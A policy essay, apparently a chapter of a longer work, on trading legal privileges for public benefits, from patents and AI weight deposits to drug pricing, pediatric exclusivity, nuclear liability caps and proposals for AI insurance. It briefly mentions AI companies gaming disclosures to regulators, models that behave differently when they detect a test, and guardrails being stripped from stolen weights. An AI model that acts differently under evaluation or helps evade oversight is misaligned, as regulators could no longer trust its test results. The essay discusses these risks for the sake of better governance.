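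So the baseline for an inventor is secrecy, and the choice depends on how long the secret would last. Suppose an invention earns π dollars a year for as long as nobody can copy it. Let r be the rate at which the inventor discounts future profits, T the length of the patent in years, and h the yearly chance that the secret gets out. Then, roughly:

value of the patent = π × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

value of the secret = π / (r + h)

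In a hypothetical example, an invention earns $10 million a year in profits and the discount rate is 10 percent. A 20-year patent on it is worth about $86 million. If the inventor keeps it secret and the secret has a 25 percent chance of leaking each year, it is worth about $29 million, so the inventor will patent it. If the chance is only 1 percent, the secret is worth about $91 million, and the inventor will keep it. The public therefore tends to miss the inventions that outsiders would take longest to work out, which are the ones it would learn most from.

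### Why patents matter little to AI developers

Developers treat model weights, training data and the details of their training methods as trade secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls trade secrecy the default protection for algorithms, partly because patents and copyright fall short. It also calls trade secrecy a poor way to protect the public interest. Nobody reviews trade secret claims in advance, so a company can claim secrecy for information that wouldn't qualify.

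Patents suit this industry badly. A list of weights is probably not patentable at all, which puts it among the inventions that Burger expected nobody to disclose. The owner of a training method can't sue for infringement until the patent issues, and half of the American applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months. By then, developers may have moved on to a better method. A developer also can't see inside a rival's data center to learn whether the rival is using its invention. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most language models, but it had also published the design in 2017, and its rivals built their businesses on it.

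A general duty to disclose could make patents more useful. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that patent owners could detect infringement more easily if competitors had to disclose how their systems work. It also suggests patenting some parts of a system and keeping others secret. That would protect developers but wouldn't teach the public much, because the enablement requirement covers only what an inventor claims. A developer could patent a feature that customers can see and keep the training recipe secret.

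### Protection for deposited secrets

A government that wants to see these secrets needs to offer something else, such as stronger legal protection for whatever a developer deposits in confidence with a regulator. The regulator would learn how the developer made the model and what it can do, without revealing this to competitors.

The offer gives developers little, because trade secret law already protects those that deposit nothing. A regulator's promise not to leak a deposit merely reduces a risk that the deposit creates. Congress could add harsher penalties for theft or make it easier to restrain former employees, but that would harm the public by reducing competition. Former employees sometimes start competing firms, as Harshaw's did with Bicron and OpenAI's did with Anthropic.

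Congress could instead bar developers that don't deposit from suing over trade secrets, but that would invite a constitutional challenge. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, which the government can't take without paying. It also held that a company had no takings claim if it submitted its data to register a pesticide and knew in advance how the agency could use them. That bargain worked because the company needed the registration to sell its pesticide, whereas no developer needs one to sell an AI model in the United States.

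*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a reward that developers might value more. A public data trust would authorize companies to train commercial models on text and images scraped from the internet, and companies would submit to checks that they had followed the trust's rules. The paper acknowledges that such regulation is difficult and could seem intrusive. The proposal also depends on training being unlawful without the authorization, which American courts haven't settled.

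Deciding what a developer should disclose is harder. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) recommends the drug industry's approach, in which companies disclose how they ran their trials but keep much about their formulations secret. Disclosing the process seems the right emphasis for AI safety. But drug makers can be open partly because patents protect their molecules, and developers have no comparable protection for their weights.

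*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that regulators routinely see confidential information, as when drug inspectors enter factories or tax authorities read company accounts. Those regulators know what to look for because the law already says what the companies must do. Governments haven't yet decided what AI companies must do. The paper also warns that AI companies might manipulate what they share, as banks have gamed financial stress tests. Access to the model itself would help, since a regulator could run its own tests and compare the results with the developer's.

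### The security objection

Publishing a model's details can make it less safe. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) warns that disclosing parameters makes it easier to steal a model or to craft inputs that fool it. It also warns that if people scored by a model, such as loan applicants, know the formula, they will change whatever they can to get a better score. The model then has to rely more on traits they can't change, including race and disability.

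The danger is greater still for the most capable models. Anyone who has the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers can remove its guardrails, and no one can recall the copies. The depositors of the soil bacterium lost little when a laboratory ordered a sample, because the patent still applied, but a developer that put its weights in a public collection would be giving them away.

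A confidential deposit avoids most of this, but a vault with every leading developer's weights would be a target for spy services. Governments don't always keep sensitive data safe. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, including files on applicants for security clearances.

One technical answer is to let a regulator use a secret without holding it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) studies inventors who must reveal an idea to an investor to get paid but fear that the investor will take it. It proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. An AI program acting for the investor examines the idea inside and either pays for it or keeps nothing. In the paper's mathematical model, this can remove the fear of theft for ideas up to a certain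 value, above which the inventor reveals only part of the idea.

A regulator could test a model's weights in the same way and take out only the results. But the value limit is a serious obstacle, since a leading model may be worth billions and researchers have repeatedly broken into sealed chips.

A simpler arrangement would leave the weights with the developer. The developer would deposit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights but reveals nothing about them. It would also deposit its training records and safety test results. Inspectors could test the model on the developer's machines and use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same model customers use. They would have to visit the developer, as drug inspectors do, but a thief who broke into the regulator's files would not get a working model.

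Some of the deposit could become public later. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* lists phased disclosure among its options, and patent law already has a version of it, keeping applications secret for up to 18 months and letting anyone use the invention after 20 years. AI methods become outdated much sooner, so a developer might lose little by publishing its training records and safety tests after three or four years. The weights should stay out of any such schedule, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model replaces it.

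## Drug patents with pricing and testing conditions

Patents do little for AI developers, but drug companies depend on them because a rival can usually copy a pill cheaply once the patent expires. This gives the government bargaining power. The United States has asked drug companies for reasonable prices in return for rights to government research, and for tests in children in return for a longer monopoly. It has also kept the power to license out inventions it funded. Only the testing condition has regularly produced what the government wanted.

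### The reasonable pricing clause

AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, went on sale in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had helped develop it, and the public expected a lower price. In 1989 NIH's parent agency adopted a "reasonable pricing" clause for exclusive licenses on government inventions and for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a company and a government laboratory share staff and materials, and the company can get an option on an exclusive license to what they invent.

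The clause called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs, but it contained no formula. According to the notice in which NIH dropped the clause in April 1995, the model license stated that no agency could "set or dictate prices". The clause would not have covered AZT, because the company selling it had neither a CRADA nor an exclusive license from the Cancer Institute.

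NIH did negotiate over two drugs, both sold by Bristol-Myers Squibb. Love (2023), in *The NIH does not enforce the statutory requirement to restrict the scope*, reports that the company agreed to sell ddI, an HIV drug, for about 30 percent less than AZT. For the cancer drug Taxol, NIH compared prices with those of 15 other products and accepted $4.87 a milligram, although it had been paying a contractor $0.25 a milligram to make the drug for trials. The results were mixed even by the account of James Love, who campaigns for cheaper medicines, spoke at one of NIH's 1994 forums on the clause, and criticized its repeal.

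NIH director Harold Varmus said that the reasonable-pricing clause had driven companies away from useful collaborations without an offsetting benefit to the public. NIH added that no law required the clause, that regulating prices was outside its expertise, and that no cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) had yet led to a product sold under an exclusive license. Supporters of the decision to drop the clause later pointed to the increase in agreements, from 32 in 1995 to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997.

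Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, showed that this jump was mostly an effect of counting. In 1996 NIH began to issue a new "materials" CRADA, which resembled the agreements it already used for sharing research materials. NIH's figures list the two types separately:

| Fiscal year | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Pricing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
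| 1987 | 10 | – | No |
| 1988 | 20 | – | No |
| 1989 | 42 | – | Adopted |
| 1990 | 32 | – | Yes |
| 1991 | 26 | – | Yes |
| 1992 | 30 | – | Yes |
| 1993 | 41 | – | Yes |
| 1994 | 31 | – | Yes |
| 1995 | 32 | – | Dropped in April |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | No |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | No |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | No |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | No |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | No |

Standard agreements averaged 32 a year from 1990 to 1995 and 40 a year from 1996 to 2000. That rise of a quarter came while NIH's budget grew by more than half, so the clause can't explain much of the apparent boom.

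The pricing clause probably did put some companies off, though. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported that Merck had told NIH it wouldn't sign CRADAs containing the clause, and that NIH was deleting it from an agreement with Pfizer to keep the company involved. At a 1994 meeting covered by BioWorld, an NIH official said the number of agreements had stayed fairly stable but warned against concluding that the clause had no effect. Nobody knows how many agreements NIH would have signed without it. The better criticism is that the clause annoyed companies while giving patients very little they could enforce.

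### March-in rights

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal money. Duane Morris' *Commerce Department Singles Out Harvard for Bayh-Dole March-In Rights Enforcement* lists their duties in return, which include reporting the inventions, trying to bring them into use and favoring American manufacturing. The agency that funded the research can "march in" by ordering the owner or an exclusive licensee to license another company on reasonable terms, and can grant the license itself if they refuse.

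The Act allows this on four grounds:

- The owner or licensee isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- It isn't reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- It isn't meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise.

NIH has refused every petition to march in on a medical product. CellPro, whose device for isolating stem cells infringed patents owned by Johns Hopkins University, asked for a license in 1997. NIH refused because the university's licensee was bringing its own device to market and patients could use CellPro's in the meantime. In 2004 campaigners petitioned over Norvir, an HIV drug whose American price Abbott had raised by about 400 percent. NIH replied that the drug was available and that Congress should deal with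 drug prices. It refused a second Norvir petition in 2013. The Army and NIH had also helped fund the research at the University of California, Los Angeles, that led to Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug. Petitioners complained that Xtandi cost Americans several times what patients paid in other wealthy countries. NIH refused in 2016 and again in 2023, when it also noted how little of the patent's life might remain by the end of the process.

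The petitions about price depend on what "reasonable terms" means. The Act defines practical use to include making an invention's benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms", and patient groups argue that an unaffordable price isn't reasonable. Birch Bayh and Robert Dole, the senators who sponsored the Act, wrote in 2002 that they hadn't meant it to let government set prices. The patient groups' reading fits the text better, since price is usually the most important term of a sale. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed guidance that would have let agencies consider price. The guidance never took effect, but the American Institute of Physics reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had not withdrawn it.

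Price-based march-in would reach only a minority of drugs. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* found that 10.9 percent of the drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 had an NIH-funded patent that might block competitors. Many of those drugs also have other patents, which a march-in license wouldn't cover.

No agency had used march-in rights by August 8, 2025, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*. That day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University, accusing it of breaching its obligations to taxpayers, as IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reports. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* lists the alleged failures, none of which concerned price: Harvard had disclosed inventions late, neglected the preference for American industry and not done enough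 to bring inventions into use.

The letter combined two powers. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains that Lutnick planned to license Harvard's patents to others, which is march-in, and to take ownership of inventions Harvard had failed to disclose on time, which falls under a separate section of the Act. Patents worth hundreds of millions of dollars could be at stake, according to Higher Ed Dive. The department opened a review but doesn't appear to have announced any license or transfer since.

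The administration was already fighting Harvard over research funding, and the university called the letter retaliation. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act, asked for oversight "applied evenly". The threat resembles the FCC's treatment of ABC. In both cases, officials threatened to use a drastic power against an institution the president was attacking, after hardly ever using that power for its stated purpose. Cancer patients had petitioned for march-in over prices for years without success, but no one outside government had filed a petition against Harvard.

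### Six months for testing drugs in children

Before 1997, more than 80 percent of approved drugs had no labeling information specific to children, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Historic milestone* (2022). Doctors prescribed adult drugs to children anyway and guessed at the dose. Companies had little reason to run trials in children, who are a small market, and a 1994 FDA appeal for more data produced very few new studies. In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months without generic competition for running such trials.

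The process begins when a company proposes studies or the FDA decides to ask for them. The FDA then issues a written request that specifies the illness, the number and design of the trials, and how many children they must enroll. The company can decline. If it accepts, it runs the trials and submits the results, and the FDA checks them against the request. If they satisfy it, the FDA adds six months to any patents and other exclusive rights that still protect the active ingredient, so a company whose protections have all expired gets no extension.

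The company gets the extra months of exclusivity even if the trials show that the drug is useless or dangerous for children, and the results go on the label either way. This is a strength of the design, since much of the evidence that some antidepressants increase suicidal thinking in children came from trials that companies ran to earn those months.

FDA staff and companies often negotiate the terms. FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress, counts 170 proposals but only 48 written requests between July 2017 and June 2020. Companies accepted 92 of the 96 requests that the agency issued in the five years to June 2020.

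A company that accepts a request may not finish the studies. By August 2010 the FDA had issued 394 written requests and granted exclusivity for 173 drugs, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. Some of the other studies were still running, but companies must have abandoned many. In those cases the public didn't get the information, but it didn't pay for it either. The FDA has since granted exclusivity for a total of 327 approved drugs (FDA's *Pediatric Exclusivity Granted*).

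Since 2003 a separate law has required companies to study certain new drugs in children, with no reward. FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) breaks down 1,313 changes to drug labels between 1998 and 2024:

| Source of the change | Labeling changes |
|---|---|
| Requirement only | 838 |
| Six-month reward only | 261 |
| Both laws | 132 |
| Earlier FDA rule that a court struck down | 48 |
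| Publicly funded studies of off-patent drugs | 34 |

The requirement has clearly done more overall than the reward. At FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), the head of the agency's pediatric office said that it drives much more research in children than the reward does. But companies are often late in meeting it. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 222 required studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies had finished 24 percent by the original deadline and 55 percent overall. Once a drug is on sale, its maker loses little by delaying a required study, and the FDA has had few ways to punish the delay. Delay can cost a company the entire reward, however, because it can get the six months only while the drug still has some protection left.

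That deadline can still be many years away. The reward gives a company a reason to finish before its patents expire, but they may expire a decade after doctors start giving the drug to children. The reward can also cover studies that the requirement can't, since the FDA may request tests for illnesses the company never studied in adults.

### What companies earned and patients paid

Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, estimated what the program was worth to companies. They chose nine of the 59 drugs for which companies submitted studies between 2002 and 2004, one from each of nine medical fields. They estimated trial costs from the study reports and compared them with the profit on six months of sales. They assumed that discounts take 10 percent of sales, variable costs take half of the rest, and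 tax takes 30 percent of what remains. Six months of sales therefore yields a profit of about 16 cents for every dollar of annual sales, before adjusting for time.

| Use of the drug | Annual sales | Cost of trials | Net return after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | $45 million | $18.9 million | −$8.9 million |
| High blood pressure | $292 million | $14.8 million | $40.9 million |
| Type 2 diabetes | $1.9 billion | $8.8 million | $134.3 million |
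| Depression and anxiety | $2.7 billion | $49.6 million | $242.4 million |
| Acid reflux | $4.0 billion | $9.9 million | $507.9 million |

The diabetes drug was the median of the nine, and the antibiotic and the reflux drug were the extremes. The reflux drug returned almost 74 times what its trials cost after tax. The trials of the depression drug failed to show that it worked in children, and its label gained a warning about suicidal behavior. Its maker still netted $242 million, not counting any sales lost because of the warning.

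These nine drugs sold unusually well. Five had sales above $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of the full 59, and the median drug among the 59 sold $181 million. On the same assumptions, that median drug would bring in about $29 million, or roughly $18 million after typical trial costs. The estimates also leave out some costs, such as developing a liquid version for small children, and they count all six months of sales as a gain even though a brand keeps some customers after generics arrive.

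Later studies also found large returns. A 2018 study by Sinha and colleagues put the median cost of the trials at $36.4 million and the median net return at $176 million, according to *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative*. In *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024) assumed that generics would take 55 percent of a brand's market, because the brand keeps some customers. They estimated that, across four cancer drugs, companies invested $156 million in trials and took in $1.24 billion from the extra months of exclusivity. Only one of the four drugs gained approval for use in children.

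Patients and their insurers pay for this through six more months of brand prices. Most of the patients are adults, who gain nothing from the trials. Suppose a drug sells $1 billion a year and generics would have taken 55 percent of its use at half the price. (The sales and the price cut are invented.) The delay then costs buyers $137.5 million. If the trials cost $40 million, buyers pay more than three times what the government would have paid to fund them directly. Under the same assumptions about generics, the delay costs buyers of the antibiotic in the table about $6 million, while its trials cost $18.9 million. So a flat six-month extension overpays the makers of best-sellers and can underpay the makers of cheap drugs that children often need.

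Sinha and colleagues suggested that policymakers consider funding the studies directly. Li and colleagues warned against cutting the reward to three months for every drug, because companies might stop testing less profitable ones such as antibiotics. Tying the reward to the cost of the trials would avoid both excessive rewards and this loss of testing, but it would give companies a reason to inflate their costs.

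### Why testing worked better than pricing

A company that accepts a written request knows how many children to enroll and what to measure. By contrast, nobody could say in advance what price would be reasonable, and NIH denied having the power to set one. Bayh-Dole's "reasonable terms" requirement is vague in the same way.

The timing also differs. Under Bayh-Dole, a university owns its invention from the start, so a dissatisfied agency has to take away rights the university already holds, against opposition from the universities and companies the agency relies on to develop its research. The FDA only has to withhold a reward the company hasn't yet earned.

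The six months could also be worth more to a company than a CRADA. Most CRADAs produced scientific knowledge rather than a product, so a company gave up little by refusing one with a pricing clause. A company that turned down a written request for a best-selling drug could give up hundreds of millions of dollars.

A government could use the same design to reward AI developers for safety research. It would specify the work, such as a study of whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and an outside body would check the finished study against the request before the developer received anything. The reward should depend on completing and publishing the study, whatever the results, so that the developer has less reason to avoid questions that might embarrass it. Extra months of exclusivity would be worth little because models go out of date so quickly. Cash or priority access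 to federal computing power would work better, in an amount based on the cost of the work rather than the developer's sales. Rewards are a poor way to get the most urgent tests done. Many of the trials in children took place after the drug was already in use, which would be too late for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The government should therefore require the tests needed before release and use rewards for additional research.

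## The cap on nuclear accident liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry owes the public after an accident. Congress passed it after the companies that might have built nuclear power plants told Congress they would not build any without a limit on their liability, whereas a drug company can turn down six extra months of exclusivity and still sell its drug. In return for the cap, plant owners have to carry insurance and, after a severe accident, give up most of their legal defenses. Several proposals for AI developers copy this law.

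### Who pays after an accident

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. A major accident seemed very unlikely, but a 1957 government study estimated that the worst case would cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had no accident record to go on and only a few plants to spread the risk across. By pooling their money, they could offer about $60 million of coverage. An accident could therefore bankrupt the utility that ran the plant, and victims could also sue the plant's suppliers.

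Under the 1957 Act, insurers covered the first $60 million of damage and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million. The Act capped liability at the total, $560 million, for suppliers as well as the plant's owner.

In 1975 Congress began to shift the government's share to the industry by requiring every reactor owner to contribute after an accident at any plant. Each new reactor enlarged this pool. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal share for large reactors disappeared in November 1982, when the agency licensed the 80th of them.

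| Year | Plant's own insurance | Pool of reactor owners | Federal government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | none | $16.3 billion |

The owner of a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for the first $500 million of coverage, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If claims from an accident exceeded $500 million, the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme would split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 percent surcharge. This pool holds no money until an accident happens. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). This annual limit protects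 the other utilities from ruin, but collecting the whole pool would take more than six years.

The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

Congress last extended the Act in 2024, until the end of 2065. The 2021 draft recommended only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the terms as reactor designs changed. Congress used several earlier extensions to demand more from the industry, but it has now given up that opportunity for 40 years.

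### What plant owners owe in return

To operate, a nuclear plant needs a license from the NRC, which keeps inspectors at each site and can shut a plant down. Strictly, the license is a mandate rather than a condition of the cap, since an owner would need one anyway. The conditions are carrying the insurance and giving up legal defenses.

Someone injured by a company often has to prove that the company was careless, and the company can respond with defenses such as the victim's own negligence. Under rules dating from 1966, if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims have to prove only their injury or damage, its cost, and that the escaped radioactive material caused it. The NRC has never declared one, and in 1980 it decided that Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American power plant, did not qualify.

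### The constitutional challenge

An environmental group, a labor union and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to overturn the cap. They won in the district court, which found that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness, and gave victims nothing in exchange for their right to full damages.

In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act gave victims a "reasonably just substitute" for an ordinary lawsuit, in which a victim might spend years proving fault and then win a judgment against a bankrupt utility. The Act provided an assured fund, removed the need to prove fault after a serious accident, and included Congress's commitment to do whatever was necessary beyond the cap. Burger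 also rejected the argument that the cap encouraged carelessness, because it did not loosen the licensing process and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses.

Burger's reasoning is convincing for accidents that cost less than the cap. For larger ones, victims would depend on a promise that a future Congress could interpret as it liked. The Court thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but Arceneaux and colleagues report that plant owners' worst-case estimates of off-site economic damage run from $6 billion to $57 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion and calculates that the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

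The case also shows how much the cap was worth to Duke. To sue, the neighbors had to show that the Act was responsible for the plants, and the district court found that Duke probably couldn't have finished them without it.

The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a legislature that caps damages to provide any substitute remedy. The decision would therefore give much less support to a law that shielded AI developers without creating a fund for victims.

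### Three Mile Island and the other claims

Nine months after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurers were ready to advance them money for living expenses. Some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses.

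The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses. That was well within the first layer of coverage, which no accident since has exceeded. From 1957 to 2018, the insurers paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including some under policies that the Act didn't require.

The scheme has clearly handled small claims well. Nobody has tested the pool, the cap or Congress's promise.

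### What the cap is worth

The value of the cap to a plant owner is the difference between the premium for full coverage and the premium for coverage up to the cap. No insurer sells full coverage, so economists have had to estimate this difference. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated to larger accidents from the premiums that owners pay for the risk they do insure. Their estimates were as high as $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the study's interpretation of the insurance arrangements, which reduced the estimates by a factor of about ten.

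Heyes later disowned both results. In the magazine Regulation (2002), he explained that the method wrongly assumes that someone at an insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe.

The $33 million figure does look too high. The cap was then about $9.5 billion and covered 103 reactors. If $33 million were the expected yearly cost, per reactor, of the damage above that cap from a $100 billion accident, the United States would have such an accident roughly every 27 years. Insurers charge extra for uncertainty, which could explain part of the gap. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office used two government studies to estimate that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

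Even a small subsidy can matter a great deal to an owner that fears ruin, as the companies' threats to stay out of the business in the 1950s suggest.

### Whether the cap weakens care

Heyes argues that a company will spend less on preventing a catastrophe if it doesn't have to pay the full cost of one. He admits that licensing can correct this, but he has little faith in regulators. He cites a Canadian lawsuit in which an economist testified that an internal Ontario Hydro memo showed the utility had discretion over safety spending even under regulation.

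Three Mile Island gives some support to the reply that a reactor's owner has plenty to lose even with capped liability. The cleanup cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims and legal expenses. Losses like that give owners a strong incentive to avoid a meltdown, but a weaker one to spend more on keeping a meltdown from spreading beyond the site, because they would lose the reactor either way.

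Defenders also argue that the pool gives owners a reason to watch each other. Cristian Trout (2024) describes how this works in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of nuclear liability coverage, sends its own engineers to inspect plants. Another insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When managers at one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

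The pool probably deserves less credit for this than its defenders give it. Congress created it in 1975, but the utilities didn't found the institute until 1979, after Three Mile Island. At the time, an accident at another company's plant could cost an owner at most $5 million for each of its own reactors. Owners had far more to fear from a public that might turn against every plant in the country and a regulator that could close them. The cap may have done little harm, but mostly because these other pressures were strong.

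### Proposals for AI developers

Trout proposes a similar law for the most capable AI models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault, and the developer alone would be liable. The law would cap that liability and make the developer insure against it.

In response to the objection that a cap makes companies less careful, he argues that bankruptcy already limits their liability, since a company can't pay more than it owns. A cap set well above a company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims. He doubts that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

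A cap at the limit of available insurance, as in the nuclear scheme, works for a startup but not for Google or Microsoft. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company and finds that the technology giants could pay that themselves. The cap would reduce what these companies owe.

Trout's later case for insurance therefore relies more on developers' behavior. They are racing for market share, and the boldest founders probably underestimate the risks. A premium turns a distant risk into a yearly bill. He recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophes, which ordinary policies mostly exclude, and he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. They couldn't meet the mandate just by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites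 AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

Other proposals add a role for government. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that a government that promises to cover the worst losses could ask for security measures, transparency and premiums in return. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would have government charge fees based on each developer's risk and spend the money on safety research. If officials could measure the risk even roughly, such fees would make companies pay for the risk they pass to the public, which the nuclear cap doesn't do.

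In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare nuclear power with aviation, health care and cybersecurity. They recommend that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and they cite Price-Anderson as proof that a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. The history doesn't support that claim. The cap persuaded utilities to enter the business, but they met the NRC's safety standards because they couldn't run a plant otherwise.

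### How well the nuclear model fits AI

Utilities wouldn't build nuclear plants without a liability cap, but AI developers are already building without one. A cap would therefore bring the public no new industry, so developers should have to give more in return for it. Government may not need to offer one at all. Nearly every state makes drivers carry liability insurance without capping what they owe, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out in arguing for compulsory AI insurance. Trout worries that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, but an insurance policy already limits what the insurer pays. A law could require a developer to carry $10 billion of coverage and leave it liable for anything beyond that.

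The argument for a public backstop is stronger if insurers won't sell the coverage. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are pulling back. An insurance mandate that only the largest developers could satisfy would drive out smaller ones, so government might have to provide the upper layer of coverage, as it did for reactors in 1957.

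When the Supreme Court considered whether the cap would encourage carelessness, it relied on a nuclear licensing process that the cap left intact. American AI developers don't need a license, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that senior figures in and around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new rules. A government that relies on liability for safety would weaken its main tool by capping it. Both insurers and the NRC inspect nuclear plants, but an AI developer's insurer might be its only inspector. At a minimum, the law would have to bar developers from releasing a covered model without proof of insurance, which would amount to a simple license.

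AI has little accident history, but insurers had no record of reactor accidents in 1957 and still offered $60 million in coverage. Trout's review of past cases suggests that insurers do fairly well with dangers they know about but can't measure precisely, such as reactor accidents, and badly with those they haven't imagined, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) suggests making insurers price hypothetical AI catastrophes, as the federal government already does for terrorist attacks. That would at least make some unimagined dangers known to insurers. But any price would go out of date quickly, because developers replace their models within months, whereas a reactor runs for decades on much the same design.

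A similar pool for AI would have few companies to share the cost. Raising $15 billion from 95 reactors takes about $158 million per reactor, while raising it from five AI developers would take $3 billion from each. The largest developers could pay that, but a younger company might fail and leave its share to the rest. Setting contributions in proportion to revenue would help, though the largest companies would then pay most of the cost of their smaller rivals' accidents.

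Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies and could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, but AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Its inspectors would need to work for the insurer rather than the members, or developers would hide what the others most need to learn.

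Harm from an AI model is harder to trace than a radiation leak, which starts at a known plant and can be mapped with instruments. A model may run on thousands of customers' computers in many countries, and a criminal may have modified it first. The nuclear scheme covers sabotage and theft, so malicious use alone wouldn't rule out coverage. It would be hard, though, to prove which model caused the harm and to decide whether its developer or its user should pay. Making the developer solely liable would settle who pays, but it would also let a careless customer escape liability. A developer that releases its model for free download may have no revenue from which to pay premiums.

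*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and whether the event involved critical infrastructure. Congress should write those criteria into the statute with a dollar threshold and let courts, rather than an agency, apply them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had discretion to decide when victims no longer had to prove fault, and it has never used that discretion in their favor.

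## Legal immunity for online platforms

The nuclear cap limits how much accident victims can collect, but they can still sue. Two American laws go further and protect internet companies from many claims altogether. Section 230, which Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996, blocks most lawsuits against a platform over what its users post. In return, platforms must do little except tell customers that parental controls exist. Section 512 of the copyright law, passed in 1998, protects platforms from paying damages when their users infringe copyright, but only if the platforms meet a list of conditions.

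Congress wrote Section 230 partly to undo a 1995 New York court ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company was safer if it moderated nothing. Section 230 lets a platform remove posts without being treated as the "publisher or speaker" of those it leaves up. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, which is why Congress addressed copyright in a separate law.

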